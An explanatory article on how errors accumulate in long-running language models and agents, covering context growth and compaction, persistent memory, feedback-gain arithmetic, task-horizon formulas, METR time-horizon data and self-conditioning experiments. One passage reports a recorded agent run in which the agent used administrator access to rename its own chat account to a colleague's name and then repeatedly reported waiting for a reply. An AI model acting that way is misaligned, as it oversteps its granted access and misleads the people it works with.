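# Error accumulation in long-running language models: context, memory and training feedback

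## How a language model's output becomes its later input

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. In nearly all of its uses as a chat assistant, coding tool or research helper, the model eventually reads text that it wrote itself, perhaps a sentence or a day earlier. Developers also train new models on the output of older ones. In either case, a mistake in the earlier text may make the later output worse, and that output then becomes input in turn. This process is usually called error accumulation, and the worry is that mistakes will lead to more mistakes until the output is worthless. That worry combines several separate claims, which can be distinguished by tracing how output becomes input.

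### Tokens, context and the agent loop

A model works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. Output therefore becomes input within a single sentence, and a page of text takes several hundred of these rounds. Ordinary generation doesn't delete tokens. If a model writes a wrong figure, it can add a correction, but the wrong figure stays in the sequence and can still influence every later prediction.

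A language model's context is all the text it reads when it produces its next output. In Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the context includes the instructions, the tool descriptions, any outside data and the whole message history. The maximum length of the context is called the context window, and it covers the tokens the model writes as well as those it reads (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The model itself keeps nothing between calls. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software sends the conversation again with every new message.

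An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it acts through tools, reads the results and acts again. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop of Codex CLI, the company's coding agent. A user might ask for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The program appends this request to a prompt that already contains instructions, a list of tools and a note on the working directory, then sends the prompt to the model. The model produces either a final answer to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a command to print the README. After a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. One pass through the loop is a step. Everything from the user's message to the final answer is a turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

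In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, unaltered, so that the servers can reuse earlier computation. A wrong conclusion from step 3 can therefore still appear word for word in the prompt at step 100. If the working directory changes partway through, Codex appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message in place, so the context contains both the outdated directory and the current one.

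Because the prompt cannot grow forever, the program replaces it with a shorter representation of the conversation when it passes a threshold. Engineers call this compaction. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary on request, and the summary became the new input. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise the message history, then continues from that summary and the five files it opened most recently. Compaction can remove an error, but it can also remove the evidence that would have exposed an error. The summary is also model output, so it can contain new mistakes.

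### Four places where an error can persist

Engineers who study dependable computer systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to agents: a fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system does not deliver what it was supposed to. *When to Intervene?* (2026) likewise treats an error as an incorrect state that may lead to failure. Defining an error as a state is useful because a mistake that leaves no trace does no harm later. Accumulation depends on where the incorrect state is, how long it stays there and what could remove it.

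*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes three places where a system can carry information forward: the context, an external store, and the model's weights. An agent that acts on the world has a fourth, the environment it changes.

A model's output becomes its later input most immediately through the context. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) notes that tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages all accumulate there. An error in any of them remains until the session ends or compaction removes it.

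Persistent memory is text that the system keeps outside the context and retrieves in later sessions or tasks. Anthropic describes a Claude model playing a Pokémon game that kept tallies in its notes across thousands of game steps and reread them after each context reset. A wrong tally would re-enter the context in the same way. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that an error in a fixed document store affects only the retrieval that returns it, whereas errors in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting become "cumulative and persistent". This effect still needs to be measured.

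The environment consists of the files, databases, accounts and sent messages that an agent leaves behind. Bolin says that the main output of a coding agent is often the code it writes on the user's machine. If that code is wrong, the agent may read it a week later, with an empty context, and assume it is correct.

The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. An error enters the weights when developers train on text that contains it, or when the training process rewards it. It can then appear in any conversation, even when nothing in the context is wrong. Chen and colleagues consider the weights the most durable store and the hardest to audit or correct. Training successive generations of models on model-written text can also make their output less diverse and less accurate, an effect known as model collapse.

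Wang and colleagues' example is a recorded run that involves two of these places, the context and the environment. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. It reported 81 more times that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing copied. Restarting the agent with a fresh context would have cleared its assumption that Alex had received the question, but the account would have stayed renamed.

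### Propagation, amplification and collapse

Error propagation means that an existing error makes a later output wrong. For example, an agent that misreads a price will get the total wrong. This is the weakest claim, and few people would dispute it.

Error amplification means that each uncorrected error leads, on average, to more than one new error. Suppose an agent notices nine out of ten misread prices before using them, and the tenth makes three totals wrong. Errors propagate, but each misreading produces only 0.3 new errors on average. If later errors behave the same way, every such chain dies out.

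Quality collapse means that output quality falls until the output is of no use, and does not return without correction from outside.

Amplification and collapse can each occur without the other. Amplification can stop short of collapse because the errors multiply in only one part of the work or because the task ends first. The run with the renamed account collapsed without amplification. It could not recover once the agent began waiting, and the false assumption behind the waiting only had to persist, without producing others. That stretch contains 81 wrong outputs but one wrong state, so anyone who claims that errors are growing should state what they counted.

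### A small model of feedback

A little arithmetic makes the difference between settling and growing precise. Let x be the number of uncorrected errors in a round, where a round may be a step, a session or a generation of training. Let b be the average number of new errors per round that would occur even with clean input. Let g, the feedback gain, be the average number of uncorrected errors in the next round that one uncorrected error leaves or causes. Then

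x(next) = g·x + b

For example, let x start at 0 and b be 0.02, which is one new error every fifty rounds. If g = 0.5, x rises toward b/(1 − g) = 0.04 and levels off there, because the errors that disappear in each round then balance the new ones. If g = 1.1, x keeps growing. It equals 0.2 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) after n rounds, which is about 23 after 50 rounds.

| Feedback gain g | x after 10 rounds | x after 50 rounds | In the long run |
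|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | settles at 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.20 | settles at 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 | grows in a straight line |
| 1.1 | 0.32 | 23.3 | grows exponentially |

After ten rounds, the values in the lower three rows are still fairly close together. A ten-round experiment with noisy counts could easily fail to distinguish a harmless system from an explosive one.

The gain g is the sum of s, the share of errors that survive a round uncorrected, and r, the number of new errors that each existing error causes per round. Over its lifetime, an error causes r/(1 − s) new ones. This number exceeds 1 exactly when s + r does, so amplification and a gain above 1 are the same condition. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), which studies groups of agents that exchange messages, similarly borrows from epidemiology and counts an error's "offspring".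 An agent that corrects one more error in ten each round lowers g by 0.1, enough to bring a gain of 1.1 down to 1.0, where errors no longer amplify. The agent doesn't have to notice an error to correct it, and *When to Intervene?* counts errors that ordinary progress on the task happens to resolve as self-recovery.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar equation, but replaces x with a list of numbers that describes how far a solution has strayed from the correct one, and g with a matrix that describes how one step changes this deviation. If the matrix shrinks every deviation, errors fade. If it stretches some of them, a given error grows only when it lies along a stretched direction and later steps do not shrink it. One agent could amplify misread instructions and reduce arithmetic errors, and a single g would average over the two.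 Cai and colleagues call their equation an analytical scaffold and make no empirical claim for it.

Lam and colleagues analyze what is in effect the case g = 1. If each rewriting of a memory adds at most a fixed amount of distortion and nothing removes any, total distortion after T rewritings is at most T times that amount. If the system also checks the memory against an unalterable log every N rewritings, the upper bound depends on N instead of T. This assumes that the check works, and actual distortion could be far below the bound.

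No real system follows the g = 1.1 row for long, because the number of possible errors is limited. A summary with thirty statements can contain at most thirty wrong ones. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) accounts for this limit with two rates, the probability c that a revision corrects a wrong answer and the probability γ that it makes a right answer wrong. If both stay constant over repeated revisions, the share of wrong answers settles at γ/(c + γ). The gain in this model is 1 − c − γ, which is always below 1, yet with γ = 0.1 and c = 0.01 the share settles at 91 per cent. A stable share of errors is therefore good only if it is low. It also does not prove that the gain was below 1 from the start, since errors that multiply at first will level off once few right answers remain.

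Researchers rarely measure g directly. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) defines an amplification factor for chains of agents as the error score of the last agent divided by that of the first, and treats values above 1 as amplification. This ratio mixes the effect of feedback with that of new errors. In the example above with g = 0.5, x rises from 0.02 in the first round to 0.04, a factor of 2, even though each individual error shrinks from round to round. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring g. It measures the distance between a model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model at each turn, then fits the change from one turn to the next as a linear function of the current distance. The slope of that line plus one corresponds to g. But distance from a reference model is at best a proxy for error,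 and measurement noise alone lowers the slope, because a reading that is high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one.

### The choice of baseline

For each of the four places, we need to know whether an error fades, levels off or grows, and compared with what baseline. Suppose an agent's work is worse at step 200 than at step 10. Its own mistakes may be feeding back, for instance through self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to err because its earlier errors are in its context. Alternatively, the later steps may be harder, or the length of the context may be the cause. Models tend to recall information less accurately as the context fills, which Anthropic calls context rot, and this could happen even if the history contained no errors.

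A good control has the same length and tasks and lacks only the error. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of design for groups of agents. The researchers run the same question twice under matched conditions, with an error injected into one run, and compare what each agent receives and produces. The reference run does not have to be correct, because the comparison measures what the injected error added. However, the researchers choose the error, and it may be easier or harder to spot than one the model would have made unprompted.

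The simplest baseline can be calculated without a second run. It assumes that each step has the same small probability of failing, regardless of what happened before, and gives the expected success rate on a long task. Chen and colleagues consider this a useful null model and find no general, empirically validated theory to replace it. Under this assumption, a long enough task almost always fails even without feedback, so a high failure rate on long tasks is not by itself evidence that errors compound.

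## What the arithmetic of long tasks predicts

The constant-failure baseline is best known as an argument that language models cannot do long tasks, which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made in 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially toward zero as n grows. With e at 1 per cent, a text of 100 tokens is correct 37 per cent of the time, and a text of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei, 2025) rejects the argument but reports the conclusion people draw from it, that models that write one token after another are "doomed" on tasks that need long answers.

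The argument assumes that errors are independent, so each token carries the same risk whatever came before it, and that no error can be undone. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether these assumptions describe any system that people run.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it can't show that mistakes cause more mistakes, although people often cite it as proof that they do. Under this assumption, each error stays in the text but causes no others, which corresponds to a feedback gain of exactly 1.

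### The horizon formula

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same premises and ask a different question. Let p = 1 − e be the probability that a single step goes right. How long can a task be before the success rate drops to some level s? Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H · ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, a model with p = 0.99 has a horizon of −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, the horizon is about 693 steps. Raising single-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore lets the model do tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

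When e is small, ln(p) is close to −e, so the 50 per cent horizon is roughly 0.69/e, and halving the error rate doubles it. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the horizon is about 69 steps. Doubling it from there requires accuracy to rise by half a percentage point, the next doubling by a quarter of a point, and the third by an eighth. Scores on a benchmark of short questions would therefore level off while the length of feasible tasks grew exponentially. This is why Sinha and colleagues call diminishing returns an illusion.

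The formula used to argue that language models must fail at long tasks also implies that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks they complete. This applies only when accuracy is already high. Going from 80 to 81 per cent per step moves the horizon only from 3.1 to 3.3 steps. The horizon also depends on how much failure a user can tolerate, since a model with p = 0.999 can manage just 10 steps if it has to succeed 99 times in 100. Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration. In their experiments, accuracy per step falls as a model's earlier mistakes accumulate in its context.

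### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

An older result does include feedback. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings of a good driver, and err with a small probability ε per step in the situations that driver met. If an error puts the car at the edge of the road, where the good driver never went, the recordings don't show how to get back, and in the worst case the program errs at every remaining step.

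Over a task of T steps, a first mistake at step t can therefore spoil T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying this by ε and summing over all t shows that the expected number of wrong steps is at most ε·T(T + 1)/2, which grows roughly as T². If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be ε·T. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 0.1 wrong steps, compared with about 5 in the worst case, where every step after the first mistake is also wrong. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the first number to 0.2 and raises the second almost fourfold, to about 19.

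The language-model counterpart is exposure bias, which Arbuzov and colleagues trace to 2015 work on recurrent networks. During training on human text, a model always continues a correct beginning, but in use it continues text it generated itself, including any mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, published a remedy in 2011. The learner drives, the expert says what to do in each state the learner reaches, the answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. The training data now includes what to do at the edge of the road. The bound on the learner's errors grows with u·ε·T, where u is the most error that a single mistake can add if the expert takes over right after it. This is linear in T as long as mistakes are repairable. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

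The T² bound is a worst case for pure imitation, and developers no longer train their leading models by imitation alone. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it wrote itself, including its mistakes, and is rewarded for reaching a correct result. This resembles the 2011 remedy, except that a reward replaces the expert. Whether it teaches a model to recover from its mistakes is an empirical question.

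### Are errors concentrated in a few decisive tokens?

Arbuzov and colleagues attack the exponential formula from another side. Most tokens in a text are easy, they argue, because grammar or nearby words determine them. Only 5 to 10 per cent are "key tokens", at which the model makes a real decision. With k key tokens among n, they replace the formula with

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

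where e_key is the error probability at a key token and e_non the much smaller one elsewhere.

Concentrating the errors on fewer tokens doesn't by itself make a correct text more likely. If 1,000 tokens each have an error rate of 1 per cent, the whole text is correct with probability 0.00004. If the same expected number of errors falls on 50 key tokens, each has an error rate of 20 per cent, and the probability is 0.8⁵⁰, or 0.00001, which is slightly worse. The key-token formula gives better odds only if the total number of expected errors is lower, and a lower e would also improve the odds in the original formula.

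The shape of the curve changes only if k grows more slowly than n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of length, much more slowly than exponentially. If k has a ceiling and the other tokens are practically free of error, reliability levels off. Arbuzov and colleagues assume this slow growth rather than measure it. Taken literally, a fixed share of 5 to 10 per cent would make k grow in proportion to n, and reliability would again fall exponentially.

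The evidence they collect from other researchers is also indirect. One study found that about 9 per cent of tokens become noticeably easier to predict with distant context, but a model could still make its worst mistake at a token that doesn't depend on distant text. They also argue that errors can't accumulate independently, because sampling several solutions to a maths problem and taking the most common answer raises accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on one benchmark. But if wrong solutions give scattered answers and right ones agree, a majority vote works even when errors at each step are independent. The objection is plausible in that a wrong adjective and a wrong sign in an equation do not carry the same risk. This lowers the effective e, but it does not yet show that long outputs escape exponential decay.

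In some tasks, almost every step is also decisive. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave models puzzles that require a sequence of moves to turn one arrangement of items into another, where a single wrong move spoils the result. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 78 per cent of the puzzles that need 10 moves and 34 per cent of those that need 30. If the risk per move were constant, it would have solved 0.78³, or 47 per cent, of the longer puzzles. Guo and colleagues explain the shortfall with a risk per step that grows with depth d, ε(d) = ε₀ + γ·d/L, where L is the number of steps over which a model can keep track of its own earlier states.

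Their model describes the risk of an error at each step, given that every earlier step was correct. The rise in that risk would therefore come from the length of the chain, and feedback from earlier errors would add to it. They fitted the parameters to the overall accuracy curve instead of measuring the risk step by step. Deeper puzzles also require a harder search, so a rising risk per step is one of several possible explanations for the curve.

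### METR's time horizon

Most work can't be measured in moves the way a puzzle can, so the best-known data on task length use human time. They come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the Berkeley evaluation group METR posts new measurements. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the agent's probability of success to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and agents usually finish the ones they solve several times faster than people do.

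Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's first analysis put the doubling time at seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months.

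The latest values are the least certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could set an upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Growth on some capabilities remained exponential, but models did worse on work that required judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models had designed useful.

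Agents may not perform as well outside the benchmark. METR itself finds that they do worse on messier tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on its internal work to argue that the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

The trend is a weak test of the exponential formula, because Sinha and colleagues' equation gives a horizon that doubles every few months if the error rate halves that often. The trend is evidence against the assumption that e is fixed from one model to the next, but it does not refute either of LeCun's premises. Testing those requires measuring how a single model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

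### Does an agent have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's success rate falls with task length the way a radioactive sample decays. If the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human-equivalent work, its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where the half-life h is its 50% time horizon. This is the exponential formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord's proposal assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at a given point if nothing has failed before.

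If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The horizon at 80% success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times as long. On its original task suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A constant hazard therefore predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

The rest of the data also count against the constant-hazard model, which one noisy measurement would not be enough to reject. In February 2026, Ord withdrew his proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, in which the success rate on a task of duration t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). The scale λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and the exponent k sets its shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises with time if k is larger and falls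 if k is smaller. Every AI model had a k significantly below 1, and most were near 0.6. At 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the duration doubles. The people in METR's data had a k of about 0.37, so relative to their own 50% horizon, their success rate on very long tasks held up even better than the AI models' did.

With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected an unusually low k for this model, but Hamilton's estimate was close to those for the other agents. Ord calls himself "pretty puzzled" and suspects there is too little data on any single model.

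METR's data record only whether each run succeeded, and the falling hazard comes from comparing short tasks with other, longer tasks. It therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run continues. That could still be true, for example if the agent takes its biggest risks early, when it interprets the instructions and picks an approach, and the remaining hours are routine.

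A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even when the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes for the agent, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. In the pooled data, the 80% horizon is 21 minutes and the 50% horizon is 118 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. At short durations, nearly all the failures are on hard tasks. At long durations, the agent fails almost all the hard tasks, so its remaining successes are on easy ones, where the hazard is low.

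METR's figures suggest that much of the effect comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50 per cent chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all six of six runs on fewer than 2 per cent of them.

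*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimates from the data how a task's difficulty for a model varies with the time it takes a person. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI system than tasks that take 2 minutes, although a constant hazard per minute would give the longer tasks fifteen times the exposure to failure. The time a task takes a person is evidently a poor measure of how many opportunities an agent has to fail.

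The pooled curve therefore cannot show whether errors make further errors more likely. Even if they did so in every run, a wide enough spread in task difficulty would still make the pooled hazard fall. The shape of the curve also matters in practice, because it determines how far users can trust an agent with work that must nearly always succeed. Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows the true 99% horizon.

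### A claim of faster decay

Contrary to Ord, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) conclude in *Beyond pass@1* that success falls faster than the constant-hazard formula predicts. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, sorted them by estimated human time, and ran each of ten open-weight models three times on every task in each of two set-ups. The figures below come from the simpler set-up, a loop of reasoning and tool calls.

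Khanal and colleagues predict a model's success rate on longer tasks by raising its rate on short tasks to a power that represents the extra length, 2 for medium tasks and 4 for long ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8 per cent of the short tasks, so the geometric prediction for long tasks is 0.758⁴, or 33.0 per cent. It solved 22.2 per cent. They see this shortfall as a sign that an agent that makes a wrong move tends to persist in it.

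Across all ten models the picture is different. Applying their rule to each model and averaging the predictions gives this comparison.

| Estimated human time | Power | Mean predicted success | Mean observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 minutes | 1 | starting value | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 2 | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 4 | 45.6% | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | none given | none given | 52.1% |

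On medium tasks, the models do slightly worse on average than the formula predicts, with six of the ten falling short. On long tasks, eight of the ten do better than predicted, and only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air do worse. The mean rises slightly on the longest tasks, which no formula based on accumulating failure can predict.

The Qwen3 30B result is weak evidence even on its own. The 75.8 per cent success rate has a margin of plus or minus 8.6 points. Raising that range to the fourth power predicts between 20 and 51 per cent, which includes the observed 22.2. The power of 4 is also a rough guess. Even the shortest long task takes a person at least six times as long as any short one, and a power of 6 would predict 19 per cent, below the observed rate. The ratio in tool calls differs between fields. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need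 only 4 to 8 calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Average scores for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but barely changed in document processing.

The geometric formula already treats the first error as fatal, so persisting in a mistake cannot push an agent's success rate below what the formula predicts. The rate can fall below the prediction only if the agent becomes more likely to make its first fatal error as the task goes on, or if the individual steps are harder in longer tasks. One of Khanal and colleagues' figures fits the second possibility. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the agent had completed even the first subtask rose from 1 per cent on short tasks to 25 per cent on the longest. Few of those runs can have failed because of errors that built up over a long stretch of successful work. The researchers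 also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a limit that affects long tasks most.

This doesn't show that errors were harmless, since pooling tasks of mixed difficulty pushes observed success above the geometric line, as it does in METR's data, and could hide some compounding. But the study doesn't establish faster-than-geometric decay as a general rule.

### What recovery does to the curve

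All these curves are attempts to infer what happened during a run from success rates. The alternative is to describe the possible steps of a run directly, without assuming that errors are permanent. Miranda proposes a chain with two states, on track and off track, where a run that is off track has some probability of getting back on track at each step, for example because a proof checker rejects a bad step and the model tries again. Miranda's post reports no measurements.

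Wang and colleagues add a third state in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. A run is clean, contaminated or failed, and a failed run stays failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. (Here r is a recovery rate, not the count of new errors it stood for in the earlier feedback model.)

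With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, an error enters a clean run about every 33 steps, and an existing error has a 5 per cent chance of becoming fatal at each step. If the agent never undoes errors (r = 0), about 5 per cent of runs are still clean after 100 steps (0.97¹⁰⁰). Another 6 per cent contain an error but have not yet failed, so 11 per cent survive. With r = 0.5, the agent undoes half of its existing errors at each step.

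| Recovery per step r | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps | Steps until half of all runs have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 73% | 268 |

The agent makes new errors at the same rate in both rows, but the chance that an error leads to failure differs. A contaminated run fails before it recovers with probability b/(r + b). This probability is 1 when r = 0. When r = 0.5, it is 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven, so the hazard per step is roughly 0.03/11, or 0.0027, instead of the 0.03 used in the formula for unrecoverable errors.

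Recovery slows the decline in surviving runs, but the decline is still exponential. After 1,000 steps, only about 7 per cent of runs survive even with r = 0.5, because any chance of permanent failure adds up eventually. If b were zero, the decline would stop. Runs would keep moving between clean and contaminated, and the contaminated share would settle at q/(q + r), which is under 6 per cent here. Collapse in the long run therefore depends on whether some errors are beyond repair, though the outcome for a task of a given length depends on the rates.

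Using illustrative values of q, b and r, Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on recovery. In this range of values, halving the rate of new errors helps about as much as doubling the recovery rate. Which is easier depends on how often real agents undo their errors, and that rate is an input to the model.

The calculation also assumes that q stays fixed, so a run that has just repaired its fifth error is no more likely to make another than a run that has made none, even though the five wrong outputs may still be in its context. Experiments by Sinha and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption.

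## How errors in the context cause further errors

Experimenters separate the effect of a context's length from the effect of its errors by holding one fixed. They either lengthen a context that contains no errors, or keep the length the same and change how many of the earlier answers are wrong.

### Length without errors

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question. They used tasks that models do well on when the text is short: school maths, multiple-choice questions, small programs, and adding three out of fifty listed numbers. Because a model could fail simply by not finding the facts in a long text, they separately asked two small open-weight models to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice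 problems perfectly from a context of 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2 per cent lower than on the short versions.

The researchers replaced the inserted text, a collection of essays, with blank spaces because the essays might have distracted the models. In one example, x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and the model had to find x3. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2, and gave no answer.

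In the strictest version of their experiment, Du and colleagues blocked the model's access to the filler altogether. The model processed the same text as in the short version, but with the question 30,000 positions further from the facts. Llama's accuracy fell from 97 to 47 per cent on the addition task and from 57 to 7 per cent on the programs. They connect this with earlier work that attributes such drops to training, which covers some positions in a text better than others.

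Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens in the context, GPT-4o scored 7 percentage points lower on school maths and no lower on addition, while Gemini 2.0 scored 6 points higher on school maths. A model can also recover lost accuracy by first copying out the relevant facts and then solving the problem from that copy alone. This raised Mistral-7B's maths score from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent with about 26,000 tokens of essays in its context.

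Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers hid a sentence in a long text, asked a question that the sentence answers, and varied only the amount of text around it. Accuracy fell as the text grew. In a test closer to everyday assistant use, they asked 306 questions about chat histories of about 113,000 tokens. Every model did better when it received only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Reasoning before answering raised scores with both the full histories and the short passages but did not close the gap.

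The chat test measures more than the effect of length, because the model also has to find the right passages among similar ones. The content of the filler affected accuracy even in the hidden-sentence test. Adding a single sentence that resembled the right answer lowered accuracy, and all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the filler's sentences than when the text made sense. Chroma works on retrieval, which selects what goes into a context, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, although it published the code so that others could repeat the tests. The newest models in both studies date from the first half of 2025. The results do not establish how much accuracy the leading models of 2026 lose to length alone.

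### Wrong answers in the history

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user sends a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

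A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A slip at turn 5 shifts every later total but counts as only one error. If accuracy per turn falls, the model must therefore be making new errors.

The researchers tested models of several sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy would have been at most about 95.5 per cent per turn, well below that of the first turn. Accuracy per turn also kept falling as the runs went on. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long stretches, but they began to make mistakes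 when they had to keep a running total, and made more when they also had to look up the numbers.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier replies in the model's history with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier reply is correct, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from the length of the history. All the histories have the same number of turns, so any further drop as the share of wrong replies rises must come from the errors.

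With a flawless history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start. It fell further with each increase in the share of wrong replies in the history, and this further drop is the evidence for self-conditioning.

Larger models handled long tasks better. When all the earlier replies in the history were correct, three very large models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100. They still got worse as the share of wrong replies rose, so scale had largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but had not removed self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning results from training on text, which teaches a model to produce a likely continuation. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same tendency lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which larger models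 do better.

### Does self-conditioning make errors run away?

Self-conditioning can still leave the error rate at a stable level. Suppose that the chance of an error at each turn is

e = a + k·f

where f is the share of earlier turns that were wrong, a is the error rate after a flawless history, and k measures how strongly the model follows its own bad example. Here k plays the part of the feedback gain, but for the share of wrong turns instead of their number. Below 1, the share settles at a/(1 − k), provided that this is less than 1, and above 1 it climbs until almost every turn is wrong.

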